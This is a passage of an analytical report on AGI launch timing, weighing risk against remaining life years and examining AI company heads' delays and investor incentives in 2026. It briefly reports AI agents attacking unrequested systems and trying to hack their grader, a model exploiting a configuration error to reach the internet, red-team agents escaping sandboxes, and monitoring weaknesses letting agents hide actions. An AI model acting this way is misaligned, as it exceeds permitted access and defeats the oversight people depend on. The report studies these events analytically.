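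An 80-year-old who wants to live to 90 and places no value on any years after that can expect, at American death rates, to live about 7.4 of the next ten years without a launch. A successful launch today would give her nearly all ten. Her break-even risk is therefore 1 − (7.4 ÷ 10), or about 26%, compared with 99% when she counted every year. It is about 19% for a 40-year-old with the same ideal and about 14% for a 20-year-old (own arithmetic).

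Older people still accept more risk than younger people, but they now gain little by taking it. At a 20% risk, launching AGI today gives an 80-year-old 8 expected years over the next decade instead of 7.4, whereas counting all 1,400 years gave her a gain of more than 1,100 years. The shorter horizon also changes when she should want AGI. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, she should still want it within a year. If it starts at 50%, she should not want it at any point in the decade, because the risk never falls fast enough to be worth taking for the years that remain. With the longer horizon, she would have waited only about three years.

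The grandmother has so little at stake herself that other people's interests decide whether she should support a launch. Compared with never launching, a launch today at a 20% risk would take about four expected years of life from a 20-year-old grandchild who also hopes to reach 90. She should therefore oppose it if she values a year of the grandchild's life at least a fifth as much as a year of her own (this report's calculation). Someone who wants to live to 90 and loves her grandchildren can say that AI is moving too fast without misunderstanding her interests.

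Advocates of speed can fairly answer that people who gave 90 as their ideal were picturing old age as it is now, and that most people chose to live forever in the informal poll that promised perfect health and youth. Even if her ideal stayed at 90, the 80-year-old would accept a risk of up to about 63% if life after AGI were twice as good as life now (own arithmetic). Her reason for haste would then be a better last ten years rather than extra centuries. But the study of hospital patients over 80 gives little reason to expect that better health alone would make her life twice as good.

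## AI company heads: the risks they state and the delays they accepted in 2026

The heads of a few AI companies have a great deal of influence on the pace of AI, while older people who tell pollsters it is moving too fast have almost none. Those company heads are middle-aged. In late 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI was 41, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was 43, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was 50, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, was 55. The person-affecting argument implies that people of those ages should wait some years for a safer launch if the starting risk is substantial.

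In September 2026 all four publicly backed a slower pace, but Anthropic and OpenAI held back their own work for a few months at most. That is closer to what the argument recommends for people in their seventies. A person's age determines what the argument would advise him to want, but it doesn't show why he acted as he did.

### What they say could go wrong

The fullest account is Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which names two developments that changed his mind. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take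 over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei measures that disaster in dollars, whereas the disaster in Bostrom's model kills everyone. Amodei expects the damage to grow as AI becomes more powerful without guardrails, and he also lists bioterrorism, loss of control and economic disruption as dangers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and that the right choices can make it "very small".

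This is only partly an objection to Bostrom, because his probability also falls with each year of safety work. Amodei usefully adds that the fall depends on how carefully developers use the time. Still, someone choosing between a delay of six weeks and one of two years needs a more precise estimate of the risk under each than "very small". A 43-year-old who counts all years equally should launch at once if the starting risk is 1%, but wait about six years if it is 5% (own arithmetic, assuming American death rates and safety progress of 10% a year).

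Altman also worries about outcomes that would not necessarily kill anyone. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that in a post on 14 September he said AI could go very badly if people lose control of the future to it, or if power concentrates in one person or company. On 30 November he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. In that post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he called the idea "not a natural position for me" and ended, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

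According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), Musk wrote that Amodei was "right" and that he had been warning of the danger for a long time. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path but that the details needed working through.

The only number in this debate that refers to Bostrom's kind of catastrophe came from Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September because he put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* also cites Anthropic's August report, which rated the risk of its models going off the rails as "low", up from "very low". The two assessments may not conflict, since Anthropic was rating its present models and Coxon was looking ten years ahead.

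### Lives saved sooner

Amodei cites the lives that faster medicine would save. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that he feels the urgency personally. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

Bostrom counts a cure that arrives a few years too late as a harm of delay. If a slowdown delayed every cure by 18 months, about 93 million people would die during the delay at the present rate of 170,000 a day (own arithmetic), though many of them would die from causes that the cures would not prevent. Amodei tells his father's story in the same essay that asks the industry to slow down, so he evidently thinks the extra safety is worth some deaths that earlier cures would have prevented.

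Olle Häggström had worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead. In his essay attacking the paper, Häggström also attacks *The Adolescence of Technology*, an earlier essay by Amodei that ends with the words "We have no time to lose." Häggström thought Amodei was clever enough to see through Bostrom's reasoning but strongly motivated to press ahead, probably more by glory and ambition than by money. Amodei's call for a slowdown counts somewhat against Häggström's prediction, but it doesn't answer his main complaint, because Anthropic is still building more capable models without having asked the public for consent.

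OpenAI also mentions medicine but ranks it lower. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman, says AI is already helping people find treatments for diseases and that it is imperative to keep building smarter systems. Altman and Brockman also commit OpenAI to giving up superintelligence if building it would mean people losing control of the future.

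On paper, OpenAI's commitment puts human control above longer life, though OpenAI itself decides when control is at stake. Someone who cared only about how many years living people have left would not make that commitment. An 80-year-old, for example, might well prefer being cured in a world run by a kind AI to dying at 89 in a world where people kept control.

People in the industry often talk about age in terms other than survival. In *What is the best age to confront AI?*, the economist Cowen asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which age was the worst to be. Clark first thought of people in their sixties who had worked on AI for years and might miss its most interesting period, and then of ten-year-olds whose schools would not keep up. Cowen suggested a 40-year-old in a fairly routine office job. Neither ranked the ages by the chance of dying before a cure or in a catastrophe.

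### What the two companies held back

Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted delays in 2026.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | About four months, February to June |
| OpenAI | Training of GPT-6 Astra, before its release | A little over two weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January |
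| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days each time |

OpenAI's 11-day pause followed a September incident in which a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access before it resumed training. That much progress in 11 days gives some support to Bostrom's expectation that safety improves fastest when researchers can work on the real system.

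Three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses that OpenAI had missed. They had found them in a pilot review earlier in the year, and agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage of training a new model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused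 For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safe.

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had also already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market prospectus, filed in October. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, but after the listing Anthropic presented it as a demonstration of responsibility. The blogger still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He adds that the company's products kept arriving on schedule.

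Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a serious problem. However, Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

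The 14-day rule causes more delay in his model, despite looking smaller, because it applies to every new generation. If Anthropic followed it throughout, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay those milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These delay estimates are all medians of very wide ranges.

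The companies are meanwhile moving faster. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At double speed, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks and, 12 weeks after the stop began, still be where last year's pace would have put it (own arithmetic).

### The replies to Amodei

The other company heads welcomed the September essay, and Altman promised to match its one immediate commitment, to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Amodei's bigger proposals needed governments. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, which he said would need government support in places because of legal obstacles, and he wanted the United States to seek an understanding with China.

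President Trump rejected the proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and reports that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given the Chinese government some reason for suspicion by insisting that a slowdown must not let China overtake. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also backed restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

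Parts of the plan still advanced. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed within weeks, called for measures similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry, and the American government took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither limits the speed of development.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes one of the most widely read newsletters on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or why he would notice in time if he were wrong. He also says that the companies are giving evaluators less access than they promised because they are reluctant to expose their intellectual property.

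Lifland disagrees about how much time is needed to make AI safe. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that companies should pause their AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

If the risk starts at 25% and "very small" means 1%, the risk would have to fall by 80% each year to reach that level in two years. If it fell by 10% a year, it would take about 31 years (own arithmetic). So the two men can agree about how dangerous AI is today and still recommend very different delays, because they disagree about how fast safety will improve.

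### The age that matches an 18-month delay

Amodei's "year or two" is much longer than any delay Anthropic or OpenAI has imposed on itself, so it is a generous test of whose interests their pace serves. For illustration, this report's own calculations in the rest of this section use the midpoint, 18 months, and assume a starting risk of 25%. They also assume American death rates, a gain of 1,400 years from a successful launch and no discounting.

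With safety progress of 10% a year, the risk falls from 25% to about 21% in 18 months. A launch at that moment is best for someone whose stopping risk, the level below which further waiting costs more than it gains, has by then reached 21%. Turning the stopping rule round gives the mortality hazard of that person:

h = (m₁ + r × p) / (1 − p) = (0.0007 + 0.105 × 0.213) / (1 − 0.213) ≈ 0.029

Americans' chance of dying within a year reaches about 2.9% at age 75. The delay therefore suits someone who is about 74 now. A delay of exactly one year suits someone about 75, and a two-year delay suits someone about 73.

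The best wait for a 43-year-old is about 14 years. His chance of reaching the long life is about 78% if he launches after 18 months and about 89% if he waits 14 years, even allowing for the chance that he dies while waiting. The best waits for the other three men are about 15 years at age 41, 11 at 50 and nine at 55. Men die at higher rates than the whole population and rich people at lower ones, which might change these waits by a year or so either way.

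The matching age depends heavily on the rate of safety progress, which nobody knows.

| Safety progress per year | Age now for which 18 months is best | Best wait for a 43-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 50 | About 7 years |
| 10% | About 74 | About 14 years |
| 50% | About 82 | About 6 years |

If the risk falls by 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that even a modest chance of dying outweighs it, and a person of about 50 would stop waiting after 18 months. If it falls by 50% a year, it is still falling fast after 18 months, so only somebody quite close to death would stop sooner. The 43-year-old should wait several times longer than 18 months in every row, but at 1% the choice hardly matters to him, because waiting seven years adds only about eight years to a life expectancy of more than a thousand.

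The gap remains even on Amodei's own optimistic view. If "greatly reduce" means that 18 months would halve the risk, then safety progress cuts the risk by about 37% a year, the matching age is about 82, and a 43-year-old should want a delay of seven or eight years.

These figures also assume, wrongly, that AGI is ready to launch today, and this error works in the other direction. If AGI would otherwise arrive in three years and the slowdown adds 18 months, the total wait is four and a half years, and the matching age falls to about 67. If AGI is further off, the matching age falls further, and a person of Amodei's age might find the ordinary pace of research slow enough.

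At the same 25% risk, Bostrom's formula gives his average person a wait of 2.8 years, near Amodei's figure. The two are similar because Bostrom assumes a constant risk of death, at a level Americans don't reach until about age 73.

### Other explanations for short delays

A company head who privately thinks the risk is low has little reason to wait. For a 43-year-old, the best delay is 18 months if the risk starts at about 2%, and nine or ten years if it starts at Coxon's 10%. The 2% figure would fit Amodei's belief that good choices can make the risks very small. It fits less well with his description of the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", unless he mostly means harms short of extinction.

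Impatience could also explain a short wait. If the 43-year-old discounts future years at 3% and expects life after AGI to be twice as good as now, his best wait at 25% risk falls from 14 years to about six. For it to fall to 18 months, he would have to expect life after AGI to be about ten times as good, as some people in Silicon Valley may well do, or discount future years at about 7%.

Rivalry is the explanation with the most direct evidence. A company that stops alone gives up its lead, and when rivals catch up the danger is the same as before. Bostrom calls this kind of pause "burning lead". He finds it relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he warns that leads are now only a few months long. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to 12 months at most. An 18-month delay would therefore last longer than any single company's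 lead, whatever its head wanted, and a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

OpenAI gives the same reason, saying that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Tech Trenches recalls that Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, which he wrote about in June, applied only if every rival did the same. The November delay has no such condition, which makes it a real change, but it is also short enough for Anthropic to bear alone.

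Company heads who keep delays short only because of rivals should want a long pause that binds everyone. Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would. So far Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and only one of his three reasons concerns rivals, which is that he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. His other two reasons, the great benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply if China and every competitor agreed to stop. Rivalry therefore explains why Anthropic's delay lasts weeks, but not why Amodei would object to a verified global halt of ten years. At a 25% risk, the person-affecting argument would recommend an even longer halt to him.

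The company heads may also be weighing things the argument leaves out, such as their country's interests or the harm of one government controlling the strongest AI, and they needn't be choosing for themselves. But adding up the interests of everyone now alive doesn't justify the short delay, because the total is highest with a wait of about 12 years, or four to five if people discount the future at 3% and life after AGI is twice as good.

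### Leaders who are neither old nor sick

Bostrom worries about the opposite failure. In the footnote mentioned earlier, he describes how a launch could be postponed forever. One cause is procrastination. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may hesitate at the edge, and a constant discount rate could explain this only if it were about 50% a minute. A leader could likewise put off a launch each time its date arrived.

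The other cause, a succession of leaders who are neither very old nor very sick, needs no weakness of will.

The ages of the four company heads fit his description. Under the stopping rule, the launch date depends on whether the leader is replaced. A single leader who is 43 today, facing a 25% risk that falls by 10% a year, would launch in about 14 years, when he is 57 and the risk is a little under 6%. If the company always replaced its leader with another 43-year-old, it would wait about 26 years, until the risk had fallen below 1.7%. At the present rate, about 1.6 billion people would die in those 26 years.

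In 2026, the longest delay that either company accepted was four months. This fits Bostrom's expectation that competition among several developers would probably prevent endless postponement. He was more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

His concern therefore applies mainly to the proposals. Amodei wants an agency with the power to lengthen the 60-to-90-day waiting period substantially, and he hopes for coordination between governments. If such a body had firm control of the pace, its members would no longer fear being overtaken, and the interests of people who can't wait would depend on someone speaking up for them. Tying each step to a stated level of safety, instead of leaving the date to the members' judgment, would partly solve this problem if evaluators could measure that level.

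The members might also not be young. Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73. At a 25% risk and 10% yearly progress, launching immediately is best for an 80-year-old, while waiting about two years is best for a 73-year-old. Trump's refusal happens to match that result, but he gave national rivalry as his reason.

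## Investors: who gains from speed and who bears the risk

AI companies can move only as fast as their investors will fund. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is the best-known investor to argue openly for speed. His argument at first sounds like Bostrom's.

### Lives, profits and China

Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." In the next line, which 404 Media quotes, he calls deaths that AI would have prevented if it had not been blocked "a form of murder". According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he also believes medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

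TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* gives his examples of preventable deaths, which range from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire in war. Preventing these deaths would save many people but would not slow ageing, so the gain per person would be far smaller than Bostrom's 1,400 years. If it added one year to an average remaining life of 40 years, the break-even risk would be about 2.4% (own arithmetic), so Andreessen's examples justify speed only if the danger is very small.

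In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023 and reproduced on buchman.co.il, Andreessen writes of "incorrect claims of AI risk" and says big AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can. If the probability of catastrophe is close to zero, delay leads to more deaths, and the young and the old have no reason to disagree about speed. Bostrom asks how much danger is worth accepting, but Andreessen mostly denies the danger, so his conclusion doesn't depend on how he values anyone's remaining years.

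The same essay says the greatest risk is that China wins global dominance in AI. The manifesto also discusses money at length. Fortune (2023) quotes its praise for a "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation that never stops.

Saving lives is less prominent in what a16z has published since the manifesto. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) described Washington's change of mood as a move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". In *Marc Andreessen* (2026), published in February, a16z advertised a conversation about productivity and what is at stake if America loses. The summary of *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) lists healthcare with law and software among the industries AI could transform, but spends more words on regulation, energy and competition with China. The firm hasn't dropped the older argument, though. On 1 January 2026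 it re-released the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the investment firm Situational Awareness, also relies on rivalry. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosopher's essay on whether nations are locked into racing, quotes his 2024 verdict on an international safety treaty: "This seems fanciful to me." (The essay is partly a reply to him.)

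Aschenbrenner's second argument concerns the long-term future rather than people alive today. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) suppose that each level of technology carries some yearly danger. A civilisation that passes through the dangerous levels twice as fast spends half as long in them and so faces half the total risk. Richer societies also spend more on safety. They conclude that faster progress across the board usually makes eventual catastrophe less likely.

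I don't think this helps the case for launching superintelligence early. The paper treats the risk of developing a technology separately from the risk of living with it. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running it sooner doesn't change the total risk. In one of its examples, safety improves over time regardless of technological progress, so acceleration raises the total risk, in the extreme case to certainty. Bostrom's assumption that the probability of catastrophe falls with each year of delay is much closer to that example than to the paper's main model.

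When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, investors talked about demand and motives. Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the proposal self-serving because a slower pace would hold back competitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management compared it to slowing from 200 mph to 195. He thought the market had overreacted when several big AI stocks fell 4% to 8%, Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports. In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the asset manager Invesco considered how a slowdown would affect computing demand and expected the worry to be short-lived.

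### What an investor can lose

A shareholder's worst case is losing "the entire amount invested", as a16z warns clients in the standard notice under its posts, while everyone else's worst case in Bostrom's model is death.

If a company's haste adds one percentage point to the chance of human extinction, the expected toll is 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic's value was expected to top $1 trillion when it listed its shares. At a value of $1 trillion, the added risk would give shareholders an expected loss of $10 billion, or $125 for each expected death (own arithmetic).

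Even that overstates how much the danger should trouble them as investors, because extinction would wipe out every other asset too. Suppose AI shares will be worth $150 if humanity survives and a safe bond $110. At a 20% chance of extinction, the expected payoffs are $120 and $88. At 50%, they are $75 and $55. The shares beat the bond by the same 36% in both cases (own arithmetic). Someone who thinks extinction is likely has a reason to spend her money sooner, but no reason to swap AI shares for bonds. Share prices are therefore very weak evidence of how likely investors think extinction is.

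A small shareholder would lose her life as well. But selling her shares wouldn't change the launch date, so her remaining years don't enter the decision, whether she is 25 or 85. Bostrom's patient, by contrast, both decides about the surgery and undergoes it.

Disasters that leave survivors, like the swarm attack Amodei feared, distribute losses differently. If a court held one company liable for $500 billion, its shareholders would lose no more than the value of their shares, and the victims would bear whatever the company's assets didn't cover. a16z's *Marc Andreessen’s 2026 Outlook* says that venture portfolios are designed to back several conflicting outcomes at once. This is a sensible way for investors to protect themselves against picking the wrong company, but accident victims have no similar protection.

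Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, shows what the law makes companies disclose about these risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists this alongside a more ordinary concern, Amodei's reputation.

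Many of the risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing end by stating that the event could harm the company's business, which is what risk factors are meant to disclose. The investor's prospectus came out of the railway manias, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, reasonably concludes that AI needs a second prospectus, written for the public.

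### Why firms race at a loss

A company head might fully weigh the risk of extinction and still not slow down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI.

When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms together put a larger share into speed, so AGI comes sooner and the chance of doom when it comes is higher. Competition helps customers in most industries, but here, as Wioletta Dziuda says in UChicago Harris (2026), "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes".

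The model also has a critical market size, measured by the number of competing firms. Above that size, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that gets there, but the firms race anyway.

A simplified example, with our own numbers rather than the paper's, shows how competition can lead a firm to build AGI when it otherwise wouldn't. AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, there is a 30% chance of catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm 300, whoever caused it. A firm with no rivals expects to gain 70 and lose 90, a total of −20, so it doesn't build. But if a rival will certainly build when the first firm doesn't, the first firm expects −90 if the rival wins and −20 if it wins itself, so it races.

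If the loss from catastrophe were 3,000 instead of 300, winning would still be better by 70, because the firm bears that loss whether or not it wins. Tan (2025) builds a related model in *The Suicide Region* to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI investment while admitting it could end in catastrophe. In ordinary investment theory, great uncertainty is a reason to wait. But in Tan's model, both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever moves first, so fear of it doesn't slow either of them down.

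A penalty that falls only on the firm responsible would deter it. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed about 233, since 30% of 233 is 70 (own arithmetic). But nobody can collect a fine after extinction, so the firm would have to pay beforehand, for instance through a deposit or an insurance premium that rises with the danger.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A cautious public AI project can have a similar effect. Extra money for each firm always brings AGI sooner. With few competitors it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of it on safety, but in a crowded race it makes catastrophe more likely. Whether the industry is crowded in this sense depends on how much firms fear catastrophe and what they expect to win, neither of which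 anyone can measure well.

The model explains why some people warn about AI while building it and why companies ask for rules. Burry's simpler theory, that leading companies want to hold back competitors, explains both too. The details of a proposal can help tell the two theories apart. A waiting period for the most capable models, like the one Amodei proposes, hurts the leading companies more than those behind them, which is some evidence against Burry's theory.

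Anthropic's statements to investors closely fit the race model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's central business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves its own successors, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down, beyond admitting outside evaluators, only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay in November was a short exception.

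### A planner who counts everyone

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the working-paper version of the 2024 model mentioned earlier, considers a decision-maker with no rivals or shareholders. This is a useful baseline for judging how far a race departs from what people would choose together.

In its simplest form, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, and each year brings a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones's planner keeps it running until

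v(c) = g / δ

- v(c) is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption.
- g is the yearly growth from AI, here 10%.
- δ is the yearly risk of extinction, here 1%.

For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. The planner runs the AI until v reaches 10.

How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction reaches one in three. At γ = 2, the wellbeing that consumption can add has a ceiling, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%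 instead of 1%, the planner never starts at either value of γ.

Jones then lets AI lower death rates. In this version the risk comes all at once, and he calculates the highest risk the planner would accept. He assumes that 1% of people die each year without AI. The last column applies Jones's formula to Bostrom's post-AGI death rate of 0.07% a year (own calculation).

| γ | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved | Death rate of 0.07% |
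|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 74% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 48% |

Longer life matters so much because, as Jones says, it comes "in the same units" as extinction risk, and its value isn't capped the way the value of consumption is. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption raises the highest acceptable extinction risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

Jones adds that the rich should be less willing to gamble than the poor, since they have more to lose and extra money does them less good. With γ = 2, an investor who consumes ten times the American average should accept a risk of no more than about 0.5% for 10% growth alone, and about 0.7% for infinite wealth. If AI also halves death rates, she should accept up to about 25% (own arithmetic, applying the planner's formula to one person). A rich investor who weighs her own life can therefore justify a serious risk by the medical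 benefits, but hardly by the financial returns.

This is the best case for thinking that wealthy backers act on Bostrom's argument. But it holds only if they are weighing their own lives, and most have no reason to, because their money won't determine when advanced AI arrives. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until safety improves, which he says may be the better choice.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that such a planner would pay a great deal to avoid the risk, and might give up transformative AI altogether if the risk could not be reduced to zero. This preference reverses only if the benefits from consumption are unlimited. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety.

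### Whether older owners could explain the speed

Older people tend to own more shares than younger people, having had longer to save. Perhaps AI companies hurry because their owners are old.

A rough test doesn't need the owners' exact ages. On the earlier assumptions, an 18-month delay suited someone of about 74, while a typical owner of 65 should want about five years (own arithmetic). For the shorter delay to suit them, the owners would have to be mostly in their mid-seventies and differ from other people of that age, who said in most polls that AI was moving too fast.

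Older shareholders would also need control to set the pace, and at Anthropic they don't have it. Mowshowitz reports that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and that together with employees they can overrule the trust set up to oversee it. Amodei, one of the founders, is 43.

Pension funds hold shares for older people but can lose money if those people live longer. A fund that has promised a new retiree income for life might expect to pay it for 20 years. If AGI ended ageing, the cost of that promise would more than double, even after discounting later payments at 3% a year (own arithmetic). The fund would need enormous gains on its AI shares to cover the increase. Its younger members could lose decades of contributions and most of their lives in a catastrophe.

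Sovereign wealth funds fit the theory even less well. Many governments set them up to save for later generations, who gain nothing from an early cure and would never be born if humanity went extinct. Anyone running such a fund strictly for that purpose would judge AI from the impersonal view and favor caution. But a manager whose annual results depend on keeping up with the market has a different incentive.

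### Money that makes delay expensive

Current contracts are based on expectations of rapid growth. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's count. Two of the largest commitments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, are at least $110 billion to Amazon over the ten years to April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI into 2029. The SpaceXAI deal alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. In the first half of the year, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month (own arithmetic).

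Anthropic is not close to running out of money. Mowshowitz says it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its reported loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes as its stock rose. But its costs are largely fixed, while its income depends on how much customers use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could strain its cash and make default on its financing more likely. The SpaceXAI payments would total about $56 billion over an 18-month delay, but that figure doesn't measure the loss from the delay, because customers would keep using the existing models.

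Valuations add to the pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 paper on insurance and frontier AI, puts earlier valuations at about 30 times annual revenue for Anthropic, 75 times for OpenAI and 800 times for xAI. At those multiples, nearly all the value lies in profits expected years from now. If investors want a 10% yearly return, delaying all profits by 18 months cuts a company's value by about 13%, or $130 billion for a company worth $1 trillion (own arithmetic). Shareholders would bear that loss, while everyone would benefit from a lower chance of extinction.

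A few financiers have supported steps that would slow AI development. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and until March the White House's adviser on AI, said that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if their unreleased models really are dangerous, but that they shouldn't get special treatment from regulators in return. Roger Altman, who founded the investment bank Evercore, suggested an agency that would vet AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines, according to a broker's Hebrew column in ynet, *למה מי שבנה את טרייד ה-AI עכשיו מבקש להאט אותו*. The broker also asks whether the managers of a listed company could hold back a product worth billions for the sake of safety. Anthropic's founders could use their votes to do so, but the company would still owe its payments to Amazon and SpaceXAI.
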